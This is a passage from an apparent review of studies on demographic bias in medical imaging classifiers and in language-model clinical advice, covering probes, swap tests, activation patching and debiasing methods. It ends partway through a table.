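For step 3, the researchers fitted one logistic curve to the model's sensitivity by age and another to its false-positive rate by age. They averaged the absolute slopes of the two curves and called the result separation. A separation of 0.01 per year means that the odds of a positive prediction change by about 10.5% per decade of age, on average (e^(0.01 × 10) ≈ 1.105).

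Brown and colleagues first applied the test to pleural effusion in the same public dataset that had given unusual results in the underdiagnosis study. Patients with effusion were on average 3.1 years older than those without. They also made a biased training set with a larger age difference and a balanced one with almost none by leaving out selected patients. They then tested a skin-disease model for acne, and a model that detects an enlarged heart in CheXpert, with race as the attribute. A positive correlation in the table means stronger encoding went with more unfairness.

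| Task | Attribute | Age difference between cases and others | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | Age | 3.1 years | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased data | Age | 11.2 years | 0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced data | Age | About 0 | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | Age | 18.6 years | 0.18 | 0.075 |
| Enlarged heart | Race (Black or White) | Not applicable | 0.47 | < 0.001 |

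The effusion results show that the same amount of encoding can be harmless or harmful. Among models whose age probes were wrong by 8.5 to 9.5 years, the average separation was 0.0016 for those trained on balanced data (a change of about 1.6% per decade) and 0.0384 for those trained on biased data (about 47% per decade). The difference arose because age was linked to disease in the biased training data, which made age useful for prediction.

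Models that encoded race more strongly had more unequal error rates for Black and White patients. This is the best evidence in this group of studies that a disease model can use race in a way that affects its errors. Some of the fairer models were also as accurate as the ordinary model.

The acne result is harder to interpret. The models encoded age strongly and missed acne more often in older patients, but Brown and colleagues found no significant link between encoding and unfairness. They suggest other possible causes, such as too few examples of a less typical presentation. However, the correlation of 0.18 is not clearly different from the 0.22 that they treat as evidence of a shortcut for effusion. Only the effusion result reached the usual significance level.

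Shortcut testing also has more general limits. The correlation indicates whether a shortcut is present, but not how much of the gap it causes. The p-values are calculated across training runs, so they do not account for chance differences among the test patients. Reducing the age information in the features can also remove signs of disease, so the researchers excluded models with an AUROC below 0.8. In the tests on age, the separation measure detects only a steady trend with age, so a model that performed badly for both the youngest and the oldest patients could look fair.

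### Residualisation

Shortcut testing requires training many networks, whereas residualisation works on a frozen embedding and needs only a new classifier. Researchers use a linear formula to predict the embedding from the attribute, subtract that prediction from the embedding, and refit the classifier with the same settings. Dependence is the resulting fall in AUROC.

For example, suppose one number in the embedding averages 0.4 for women and −0.2 for men. Subtracting each group's average from its members' values removes the average difference between the sexes but keeps each patient's distance from their group's average. A woman with a value of 0.9 and a man with a value of 0.3 therefore both end up at 0.5.

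Kim and colleagues did this with 230,697 frontal X-rays from 60,518 MIMIC patients. They tested 24 attributes: age, sex, race, body mass index and 20 diagnoses. The classifiers detected ten findings, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart. The main analysis used six encoders that had not been trained on MIMIC images, giving 1,440 combinations of attribute, finding and encoder. The table shows the five attributes with the highest dependence, as well as race and sex.

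| Attribute | Encoding (AUROC) | Average fall in AUROC | Rank of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 | 1 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.015 | 2 |
| Age | Not comparable | 0.012 | 3 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.708 | 0.011 | 4 |
| Anaemia | 0.672 | 0.009 | 5 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 | 14 |
| Sex | 0.942 | Under 0.001 | 21 |

Sex was the most strongly encoded attribute, and removing it made almost no difference. Heart failure was harder to predict from the embedding but mattered at least 18 times as much. (For age, the researchers measured encoding as the share of variation that the embedding explained, which was 55.5%.)

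An attribute's association with the finding itself was a better guide to dependence. Kim and colleagues measured this association with an odds ratio. If 30 of 100 patients with heart failure have an enlarged heart, compared with 10 of 100 other patients, the odds ratio is (30/70)/(10/90), or about 3.9. The size of the odds ratio, on a logarithmic scale, explained 50.6% of the variation in dependence. Among the yes-or-no attributes, adding the strength of encoding explained only another 0.6%. The ranking of attributes was nearly the same for all six encoders.

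Part of this relationship is almost automatic, because heart failure can enlarge the heart and cause fluid to build up in and around the lungs, and the ten findings include all of these signs. Subtracting the average difference between patients with and without heart failure therefore removes some of the signs the classifier is supposed to detect. So the fall of 0.018 does not mean that the classifier first recognised heart failure and then used it as a clue.

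The odds ratio is also an incomplete explanation. On average, race was about as strongly associated with the findings as age was, but removing race lowered the AUROC by only an eighth as much as removing age did. Kim and colleagues say that the associations with race were concentrated in a few findings and came largely from other illnesses.

### Did removing race narrow the gap?

Kim and colleagues also measured the gap in AUROC between the racial groups with the highest and lowest values. Across the ten findings and nine encoders, three of them trained on MIMIC images, the gap averaged 0.069. They compare this with the 0.0015 fall in AUROC from removing race, but the two numbers measure different things. It is more informative to test whether the gap changes when race is removed.

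In the six main encoders, removing race hardly narrowed the average gap, which went from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation instead widened it to 0.079, as did removing all three. In a separate test, removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age lowered the overall AUROC by 0.026 but did not consistently narrow the gaps by sex or age. Those gaps shrank in 58 of 120 comparisons, about as often as they would by chance.

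One reason may be that much of the racial gap is noise. The gap is the highest of four estimates minus the lowest, so it will be above zero even if the groups do not differ. If all four groups had a true AUROC of 0.80 and each estimate had a standard error of 0.02, the measured gap would average about 0.04. When Kim and colleagues averaged the AUROC within each group, the four values ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767. They point out that the confidence intervals for the gaps exclude zero, but this is weak evidence of a real difference because the gap cannot be negative.

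Lotfinia and colleagues estimated how much of the racial gap in AUROC could be due to chance, using patients from the same hospital. Their median gap was 0.060, and they would have expected 0.046 even if all the groups had the same true AUROC. This estimate does not apply exactly to the other study, because the two studies grouped patients differently and only Lotfinia and colleagues counted a finding as absent when the report did not mention it. But if most of a gap is due to chance, removing race from the embedding cannot close it.

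Another limit is that the method removes only the linear signal. A nonlinear probe could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91 afterwards, so a neural network fitted to the altered embeddings might use either. As a check, Kim and colleagues removed five attributes with a nonlinear form of concept erasure. Sex and race still had the smallest effects, about a fifth as large as that of heart failure.

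The main results come from a single hospital, and many of the patients were very ill, with 60.5% of the X-rays taken on portable machines. In a smaller check on CheXpert, removing race also had almost no effect on AUROC and a racial gap remained, but CheXpert lacks the diagnoses needed to test the other findings. The study also used only frozen embeddings, while hospitals often use models whose encoders were fine-tuned for a specific task. Fine-tuning could make the encoder rely on demographics more or less.

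### One threshold for every group

A shared threshold can produce different errors in two groups even if the model ranks patients equally well in both. Suppose the scores in one group follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for diseased patients and 0 for healthy ones, and the threshold is 0.5. In a second group, every score is 0.3 lower.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
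| Average score, diseased | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Average score, healthy | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Sensitivity | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| False-positive rate | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.76 |

In Group 2, the model misses more disease and raises fewer false alarms. The AUROC does not change, because the scores of diseased and healthy patients in Group 2 are as far apart as before.

Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether real models behave like this. They trained 133 classifiers on frozen embeddings from 13 public encoders: 117 for chest X-rays and eight each for skin and retinal images. Each classifier had a single threshold, chosen to detect 80% of cases in a validation set. To estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce, they drew patients at random 1,000 times, keeping all of each patient's images together.

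The table shows how many of the 117 chest X-ray models had a statistically significant racial gap at each of the two hospitals that had recorded race.

| Hospital dataset | Models with a gap in AUROC | Models with a gap in false-positive rate | Median gap in false-positive rate | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 0 | 107 | 12 points | 4 points |
| CheXpert | 0 | 54 | 6 points | 3 points |

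Groups with fewer false positives tended to have more missed disease. In MIMIC, the racial group with the lowest false-positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 models, compared with about 29 expected by chance. Among patients under 40, the median model detected 50% of findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients, with false-positive rates of 13% and 28%, respectively. A shift in scores produces this pattern. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the same trade-off and interpreted it as selective underdiagnosis.

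The results differed by attribute. Within hospitals, 64 of the 117 models ranked patients significantly more accurately in some age groups than in others, so changing the threshold alone would not make the models equally accurate across ages. False-positive rates often differed between the sexes, but AUROC differed significantly in only one of five datasets, mostly for enlarged hearts.

Lotfinia and colleagues also show two ways an audit can go wrong. When they pooled patients from all the hospitals, 40 models had a significant racial gap in AUROC, but some of the apparent difference between races was a difference between hospitals, because Black, Asian and Hispanic patients came from the two hospitals in different proportions. When they assigned race to patients at random, a test that treated every image as independent found a significant gap in false-positive rate 52% of the time, compared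 with the expected 5% for a test that resampled patients.

The lack of significant AUROC gaps does not prove that the models ranked every group equally well. In MIMIC, a racial gap in AUROC typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant, even before correcting for testing many models. The racial differences in sensitivity were also not significant within either hospital, although a simple shift should change both error rates. Gaps in sensitivity are harder to detect because there are usually fewer patients with a finding than without it.

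### Why scores and errors shift

A threshold explains how equal ranking can lead to unequal errors, but not why one group's scores are lower. The scores may be lower because the group has fewer or milder cases, even if the classifier ignores race. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the share of images positive for a finding differed between racial groups by up to 20 percentage points.

The type of X-ray also matters. Staff often use portable machines for patients too ill to stand, and the images look different. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients within the same hospital, age band and X-ray view, 88 of the 117 models still had a significant racial gap in false-positive rate. Age and view therefore do not fully explain the gap.

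*Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) warns that labels may be especially unreliable for patients with many X-rays. It found as many as 184 images of one patient in one dataset and 89 in CheXpert. More than half of the patients with disease had over five images, compared with fewer than a quarter of those without it. The study used one image per patient to keep a few people from dominating the results.

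Finally, the same disease may look different in different groups. Brown and colleagues give the example of inherited hair loss, which follows one pattern in men and another in women. A model trained mostly on men could miss the condition in women because it has seen too few examples of the female pattern, even if it doesn't use sex as a shortcut.

### Why the studies disagree

Brown and colleagues found an association between encoding and unfairness for age and race, and *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) concludes that encoding demographic attributes leads to unfairness.

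Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, reached a different conclusion with RAD-DINO, the X-ray encoder from the previous section. They froze the encoder and trained different small networks, called adapters, to turn its output into features for eight disease labels. One adapter could combine features from any four of the encoder's 12 layers. Race probes reached AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.88 with layers 2 to 5 and 0.95 with layers 9 to 12, yet the early layers had some of the largest gaps in disease AUROC between groups. Across all adapters and layer combinations, the researchers found no consistent relationship between how strongly the features encoded demographics and how large the gaps were.

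The studies differ in what they changed and in how they measured unfairness.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Measure of unfairness | Link with encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Encoding of age or race while training the whole network | Error rates at a threshold | Yes, in three of five tests |
| Kim and colleagues | Linear race signal in frozen embeddings | AUROC gap | None found |
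| Gupta and colleagues | Adapter and layers of one frozen encoder | AUROC gap | No consistent link |
| Lotfinia and colleagues | Encoder and its training | AUROC and error rates | Gaps similar for all encoders |

The measure of unfairness is probably the most important difference. If a classifier uses race to lower every score in one group by the same amount, the AUROC within that group does not change, and the overall AUROC barely changes. In the example with bell curves, if Group 2 makes up a fifth of the patients and disease is equally common in both groups, the shift lowers Group 2's sensitivity by 11 percentage points but lowers the overall AUROC only from 0.760 to 0.759. The small effect that Kim and colleagues found when they removed race therefore does not rule out a large effect on errors at a threshold. They reported gaps of 0.14 to 0.17 in false-positive rate by age and race, but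 after removing race they remeasured the racial gap only in AUROC.

The training method also matters. Brown and colleagues trained the whole network, so it could develop features that mix race with disease, while Kim and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to fixed features from a model that other developers had trained. Brown's networks had more opportunity to learn a shortcut, and they are more like the models that developers train for a single disease.

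The training data determine whether a demographic shortcut is useful. When Brown and colleagues made age a better predictor of effusion in the training data, they found a strong link between encoding age and unfairness. Balancing the ages removed that link. Comparing different encoders on one dataset keeps the relationship between demographics and disease fixed, so it can miss effects that depend on that relationship.

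The main evidence against the view that encoding drives the gaps comes from Lotfinia and colleagues, who did measure errors at a threshold. Within hospitals, the median racial gap in false-positive rate was 9.2 percentage points for the public encoders, 9.3 for an encoder with random weights, and 9.6 for encoders the researchers trained on racially balanced images. For encoders they trained on X-rays paired with reports, the gap was 9.2 points when they removed demographic terms from the reports and 10.2 when they added the patient's race, sex and age. If stronger encoding were the main cause, the untrained encoder should have had a smaller gap. But Glocker and colleagues found that even random weights preserve some information about race, so a classifier could still have used it.

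For race in chest X-rays, the evidence suggests that unequal errors usually come from differences between the groups' patients and from using the same threshold for every group, with shortcuts adding to them in some models. An audit therefore has to measure each group's error rates directly, since a probe's score cannot predict them. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) similarly argues that encoding group membership is not in itself a fairness violation. It adds that encoding can sometimes help a model avoid biases built into human categories of patients, although any model that encodes demographics can discriminate.

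That capacity matters most when the labels are wrong for one group. If doctors overlooked a disease in women, a model that can identify women can learn a separate, faulty rule for them. Jones and colleagues showed this effect in experiments with deliberately mislabelled images. How easily a model can do this depends on the images. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports AUROCs for predicting group membership from 0.642 to 0.986 across 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. Neither residualisation nor a matched test set would reveal the faulty rule if the test labels contained the same mistakes.

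## How do language models carry demographics into medical advice?

In the models described so far, an encoder turns a patient's data into a vector and a downstream model uses that vector. A large language model does both jobs, taking the case as text and producing advice as text. Demographics therefore usually appear in the prompt as words, such as "a 38-year-old Black woman". When the prompt omits them, the model can still infer them from a name, a pronoun or other details, much as classifiers inferred race from redacted nursing notes.

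The model splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each one a vector. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The intermediate vectors, called activations, serve as the patient representation, although the information about one patient is spread across many tokens and layers rather than held in a single vector. Finally, the model computes a score, or logit, for each possible next token. The higher the logit for "Yes" compared with "No", the more likely the model is to answer "Yes".

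### Swapping one detail of a case

A written attribute is easy to change, which allows a test that researchers could not run on X-rays. They keep the case fixed, change only the stated attribute, and compare the recommended tests and treatments. The formula in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) is

x_ij = x_i ⊕ c_j

where x_i is a clinical case, c_j is a single phrase about the patient, such as a lack of insurance, and ⊕ means adding the phrase to the case. The answer to x_i alone is the baseline. This is simpler than counterfactual fairness, because it changes a phrase without working out how the patient's history would have differed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also compares the models' explanations, since a model could keep its answer and change its reasons.

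Studies usually report a flip rate, the share of prompt pairs in which the answer changes when the patient's demographics are swapped. This rate is hard to interpret alone, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Researchers estimate this random variation by sending identical prompts more than once. If the answer changes in 12% of swapped pairs and 10% of identical pairs, the swap explains few of the changes. Researchers can also check the direction of the changes, since random changes should favour each group about equally often.

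### The largest swap tests

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested whether patients' backgrounds change the medical advice language models give. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients. The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models also directed Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients more often to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. These patterns appeared in all nine models.

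Mad in America's *AI Medical Advice Biased Against Marginalized People* quotes the researchers as saying that models recommended mental health interventions for LGBTQIA+ people "approximately six to seven times more often than clinically indicated". The baseline for this ratio is unclear. If the models recommended too much of this care for everyone, the LGBTQIA+ label would explain only part of the ratio. The review instead describes the ratio as a comparison with other groups, which would make the label's effect much larger.

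*LLM-Guided Pain Management* ran an even larger test, collecting 3.4 million responses from ten models on 1,000 cases of acute pain, each in 34 versions. The models often recommended more or stronger opioids for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients, while rating the same patients as high risk. They also gave low-income and unemployed patients higher risk scores, but recommended opioids for them less often. Concern about risk therefore cannot explain both patterns.

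*Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 invented cases. Each case had a neutral version and 33 versions that described the patient. The models answered five yes-or-no questions ten times for each version, giving 2.04 million responses. The largest differences were in mental health referrals when the diagnosis was unclear. Compared with the neutral version, referrals were 12.2 percentage points lower for Black transgender women and 7.7 points lower for homeless patients.

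This is the opposite of the pattern in the 2025 study, where homeless and LGBTQIA+ labels led to more mental health assessments. The effect of a label seems to depend on the complaint and the question, so an audit of one clinical task may not apply to another. Tessler and colleagues also found smaller differences when the case contained clearer diagnostic information. Their confidence intervals are about two points either way, but they used only 100 cases, so results for other dizziness patients could differ by more than that.

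### Gender swaps in emergency triage

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) built cases from emergency records at the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-IV data. They asked five models to rate each patient's urgency from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). In 9,346 pairs of cases, the two versions differed only in the patient's gender and first name. They also ran the test with name, age and gender removed. The two versions should then be identical, so any remaining differences in the ratings show roughly how often ratings change by chance.

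The last two columns split the flips by which version of the patient the model rated as less urgent. They are calculated from the study's reported flip rates and ratios.

| Model | Flip rate | Flip rate, identity removed | Woman less urgent | Man less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 21.0% | 22.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
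| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 5.2% | 4.7% |

The study treats any flip rate above 5% as a sign of sensitivity to gender, and all five models exceeded that. But three of them changed their answers about as often, or more often, when the prompts were the same. Nemotron's 43.8% is therefore mostly evidence that the model is unstable. (The comparison is rough, because removing age also makes some cases harder to rate.)

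DeepSeek has the clearest bias against women, even though its flip rate is no higher than its noise floor. It rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as the man, an imbalance that random changes would not produce. Nearly all of Gemini's flips came from the swap, but they disadvantaged women only slightly more often than men. When the researchers changed the gender word but kept the name, Gemini's flips were evenly balanced, while DeepSeek's still disadvantaged women 1.57 times as often as men.

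### Race, sex and pain relief

In the United States, Black and other minority patients receive less pain treatment than White patients, so a model trained on medical text might reproduce this difference. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested for it in 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several models with downloadable weights. They used six cases of their own and 50 from Q-Pain, a public set of pain cases by a clinical expert. Some prompts stated the patient's race and sex, and others only suggested them through a name.

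None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was significant after correction for the number of tests. Correcting only for the tests within each model left six significant differences, all higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients. In the largest, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered Black men an opioid about 10 percentage points more often than White men. *LLM-Guided Pain Management* found larger differences, but the direction for Black patients was the same in both studies and opposite to the human pattern.

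The study is good evidence that pain ratings were nearly equal across demographic groups. On Q-Pain, it could rule out differences larger than about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. For opioid offers, differences of up to 16 percentage points remained possible in some comparisons. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. For the same White male patients, the share of responses choosing the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models.

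The study also shows two ways a swap test can mislead. In a pilot, the prompt included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied that number every time, so the test could not have detected bias in them. The main test used two White male names, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. Gemma 3 rated other patients' pain 0.13 points higher than Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Walsh's. If the test had used only Baker, the effect of one name would have looked like a difference between groups.

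*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) examines a product that patients use directly. In urgent cases with a clear answer, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 17.0% of responses when the prompt described the patient as Black (19 of 112) and 14.3% when the prompt did not state race (16 of 112). The difference was not significant (odds ratio 1.96, 95% interval 0.51 to 7.53), but the test was too small to rule out a large one. The test did find that, in borderline cases, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation more often when the prompt contained an anchoring statement, such as someone playing down the symptoms (13.3% vs. 3.3%).

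### When should the advice change?

A recommendation that differs between demographic groups can be correct. Pregnancy is a possible cause of abdominal pain only in some patients, and age affects the risk of many diseases. Young and Matthews therefore excluded pregnancy, prostate and similar cases from their triage pairs. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) uses cases that clinicians designed to have the same appropriate first diagnostic steps for both sexes.

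A change in advice is generally justified if the demographic attribute alters the probability of a disease, or the benefits or risks of a treatment, given everything else in the case. The change must also be the right size. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 76% of Americans with multiple sclerosis are women, so the disease is roughly three times as common in women as in men. If a man's symptoms give him a 10% chance of having it, and those symptoms are equally informative in both sexes, a woman with the same symptoms has about a 26% chance, which could justify an earlier scan. If the evidence put the man's chance at 95%, hers would be about 98%, and both should get the same advice.

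Language models can correctly associate a disease with a demographic group but exaggerate the association. When Ahsan and colleagues asked a small open model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, 94% of them were women. A model that used this proportion for diagnosis would give the woman in the first example a 64% chance of having the disease instead of 26%.

Assumptions about groups have more influence when other evidence is weak, which may be why the differences in the dizziness study shrank in clearer cases. This explanation does not justify the differences. A homeless patient may need a different discharge plan, but homelessness is not an obvious reason to refer patients for mental health care less often.

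Whether a patient's race should affect a model's answer also depends on the task. *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) uses the example of uterine fibroids, which are more common among Black women. Race is therefore relevant to estimating how common the disease is in a population. But if a doctor asks a model what evidence of fibroids a patient's notes contain, changing only her race should not change the answer.

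### Copying activations between prompts

A swap test can detect that a word changed the advice, but it does not locate the information inside the model. Activation patching does this by copying activations from one prompt into another and observing the output. Ahsan and colleagues used it on OLMo-7B-Instruct:

1. Ask the model to describe a patient with a disease that it associates with women, such as multiple sclerosis.
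2. Give it the prompt "The patient is Male" and save the activations of the word "Male" at one layer.
3. Repeat the first prompt, replacing one token's activations at the same layer with the saved ones.
4. Measure how much the probability of the word "Male" rises.

If p is the original probability and p* is the probability after patching, then

rewrite score = (p* − p) / (1 − p)

A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model is now certain to write "Male". For example, a rise in the probability of "Male" from 0.06 to 0.53 gives a score of 0.5.

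The strongest effect came from layer 18, in the middle of the network, at the last piece of the disease's name. Copying the activations at their original strength did little, but doubling them made every invented patient male and left the rest of the description largely unchanged. Activations from the word "prostate" also worked. They changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about people's jobs, so the model seems to use the same signal for gender outside medicine.

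Race was more spread out across layers than gender. Patching affected it at layer 4 and at layers 18 to 20, but patching a single layer had less effect than it did for gender. Patching several neighbouring layers together had more effect.

The researchers then tested whether these signals affect a clinical judgement. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, excluded any that mentioned depression, and replaced gendered words with neutral ones. They patched in a gender or a race and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. The table shows the percentage-point difference in how often the model answered yes. The second column is from a separate test in which they stated the attribute in the prompt.

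| Comparison | Patched attribute | Stated attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 3.50 ± 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Black minus White patients | 8.25 ± 5.8 | 4.3 |

The patched results are averages over four wordings of the question, and the spread is wide. The researchers also doubled the activations, so the effect may not match that of an ordinary prompt. Patching race had nearly twice the effect of stating it. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so a small difference between women and men might be partly justified, but the study has no correct answers to check this against.

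Patching also moved the correct diagnosis within the model's list of possibilities, by an average of 0.24 places for gender and 0.08 for race. Each result comes from a single case, so it is weak evidence about diagnosis in general.

### Finding race with a sparse autoencoder

Patching replaces a whole vector of activations, which may contain more than gender or race. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate that vector into individual concepts. It is a small network that learns to rebuild the activations h from a much longer list of numbers z, most of which are zero:

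h ≈ Wz + b

Each number in z is called a latent. Researchers work out what a latent represents by finding the text that makes it largest. They can then raise the latent to steer the model, or set it to zero. In both cases, they rebuild the activations from the changed z and put them back into the model.

Ahsan and Wallace applied existing autoencoders, each with about 16,000 latents, to two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They used hospital discharge summaries, only 4.3% of which mentioned race, and looked for latents that predicted whether a patient was Black or White. The best single latent had an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. These latents responded to "African American" and to conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. They also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and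 imprisonment.

To test whether the latent affects decisions, the researchers raised it while asking the models if each of 500 patients was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "Yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Raising latents for White patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason, so a doctor reading them would not have known that race had affected the answer.

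Ahsan and Wallace chose how far to raise the latent using a score that increased with both more fluent text and more "Yes" answers. This favours a large effect, so the sizes of these increases don't estimate bias in ordinary use. The contrast between the Black and White latents is better evidence of a harmful association.

### Where steering helped and where it failed

The researchers next tried to reduce bias by setting the Black latent to zero, and compared this with instructing the model to avoid stereotyped demographics. In the first task, the model had to invent a patient with a given condition. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

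| Condition | Model | No change | With instruction | Latent set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2 billion | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2 billion | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9 billion | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Changing the latent worked better than the instruction for all three conditions. But no real doctor needs a model to invent a patient's race, so the researchers also tried five more realistic tests. In three, the models looked for evidence of these conditions in hospital summaries, and in the other two they decided whether to offer pain relief in Q-Pain cases. Ahsan and Wallace stated the patient's race in each case and compared the logits for "Yes" and "No":

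Δ = (logit Yes − logit No for a Black patient) − (logit Yes − logit No for a White patient)

Before any intervention, Δ was significantly different from zero in all five tests. It was largest for fibroids, at 0.51, which is enough to raise the probability of "Yes" from 50% to 62%. Setting all the race-related latents to zero reduced Δ for fibroids by only about 0.05. It reduced the Δ of 0.18 for high blood pressure in pregnancy by 0.03 and had no effect in the other three tests. Changing latents in five layers at once did not help.

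A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five tests. In the fifth, on cocaine abuse, it overcorrected and made "Yes" more likely for White patients. In Omar and colleagues' study, instructions reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases, according to UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that the model may mix race with clinical concepts when it processes real notes. If so, removing a few race latents leaves much of the information about race in place, and removing the mixed concepts could make the advice less accurate.

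### Do these results apply to models now in use?

Methods that examine activations can find links that swap tests miss, because a swap covers only the cues that researchers think to write. An autoencoder can reveal an unexpected link, such as the one between race and imprisonment. However, these methods require access to the model's activations, which the developers of closed models such as ChatGPT do not give to the public, while swap tests need only the model's answers.

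The general finding that medical text activates racial associations inside a model probably extends beyond Gemma 2, since Ahsan and Wallace found similar examples in gpt-oss-20b, a larger open model from OpenAI. The details are less likely to carry over. Another model may not store gender at layer 18, and even the two Gemma models differed on pain relief. The smaller one leaned towards offering it to Black patients (Δ = 0.17) and the larger one against (Δ = −0.20).

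Young and Matthews tested 14 newer models on the same Q-Pain cases and found no sign that they disadvantaged Black patients. Newer models may have weaker associations, but the difference in method could also explain the result. A logit difference of −0.20 lowers a 50% probability of offering pain relief to 45%, but lowers a 95% probability only to 94%. About half the configurations in the newer study offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time, so a similar internal association would hardly have changed those configurations' answers.

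The closed models in the 2026 swap tests were mostly their developers' smaller, cheaper versions, so the results may not hold for the strongest ones. Settings also affect a model's advice. When Young and Matthews turned on step-by-step reasoning in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it offered opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often across all patients. A hospital would therefore need to run the swap test on the exact model, prompt and settings it plans to use.

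## Does removing demographic information make decisions fairer?

Setting race-related signals to zero inside a language model did little to reduce bias on realistic clinical questions. When a separate classifier takes the patient vector as input, developers can instead remove the demographic attribute from the vector before fitting the classifier. In one 2026 study, this cut the gap between age groups in how often illness was missed on chest X-rays by two-thirds. But removal lowers accuracy wherever a disease is more common in one group, and a gap closed at one hospital can reappear at another.

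### Training an encoder against an adversary

FairPol, the policy method described earlier, used adversarial training. A second network, the adversary, tries to predict the attribute from the representation, and training rewards the encoder when it fails. If E is the encoder, f the disease classifier and a the adversary, the two losses are

L_adversary = error of a(E(x)) in predicting the group

L_encoder = error of f(E(x)) in predicting disease − λ × L_adversary

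Developers alternate between updating the adversary to lower the first loss and updating the encoder and disease classifier to lower the second. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024) describes most methods in this field as variations on the same pattern, with one term for the task and another for fairness.

The weight λ determines how much diagnostic accuracy the developers will give up to hide sex. Suppose one encoder has a disease error of 0.40 and an adversary error of 0.10, so the adversary predicts sex easily. A second has a disease error of 0.45 and an adversary error of 0.69, the same as guessing between two equal groups. With λ = 0.5, the first encoder's loss is 0.35 and the second's is about 0.11, so training selects the second, which hides sex. With λ = 0.05, the losses are about 0.40 and 0.42, so training selects the first, which is more accurate.

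An adversary can also fail to detect remaining demographic information because it is too simple or poorly trained. Auditors therefore need to fit a new probe to the finished representation to check for it.

### Hiding sex and age in CT embeddings

Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Medical AI*, applied adversarial training to the embeddings of a foundation model for CT scans. They left the model unchanged and added a small network that compresses each embedding from 1,408 numbers to 500 and then rebuilds it. An adversary tried to predict sex and age from the 500 numbers. This training used no cancer labels, so in principle the new embeddings could serve many tasks.

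The data came from a US lung-cancer screening trial, with 10,299 patients for training and 2,199 for testing. A linear probe's AUROC for sex fell from 0.999 to 0.669. The average error in predicting age rose from 2.7 to 4.2 years, about the same error as guessing the average age for everyone. The researchers used only linear probes, so a neural network might still recover more information about sex and age.

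Debiasing did not change the accuracy of lung cancer predictions, which stayed at 98.6% for cancer within one year and 97.7% for cancer within two. This is weak evidence, because cancer is rare in a screening programme. If 1.4% of scans preceded a cancer, a model that never predicted cancer would also be right 98.6% of the time. The reported AUROCs are more informative and were slightly higher after debiasing, but tests of different sizes for the compressed embedding show a clear trade-off.

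| Numbers kept | AUROC for sex | AUROC for cancer within one year | AUROC for cancer within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
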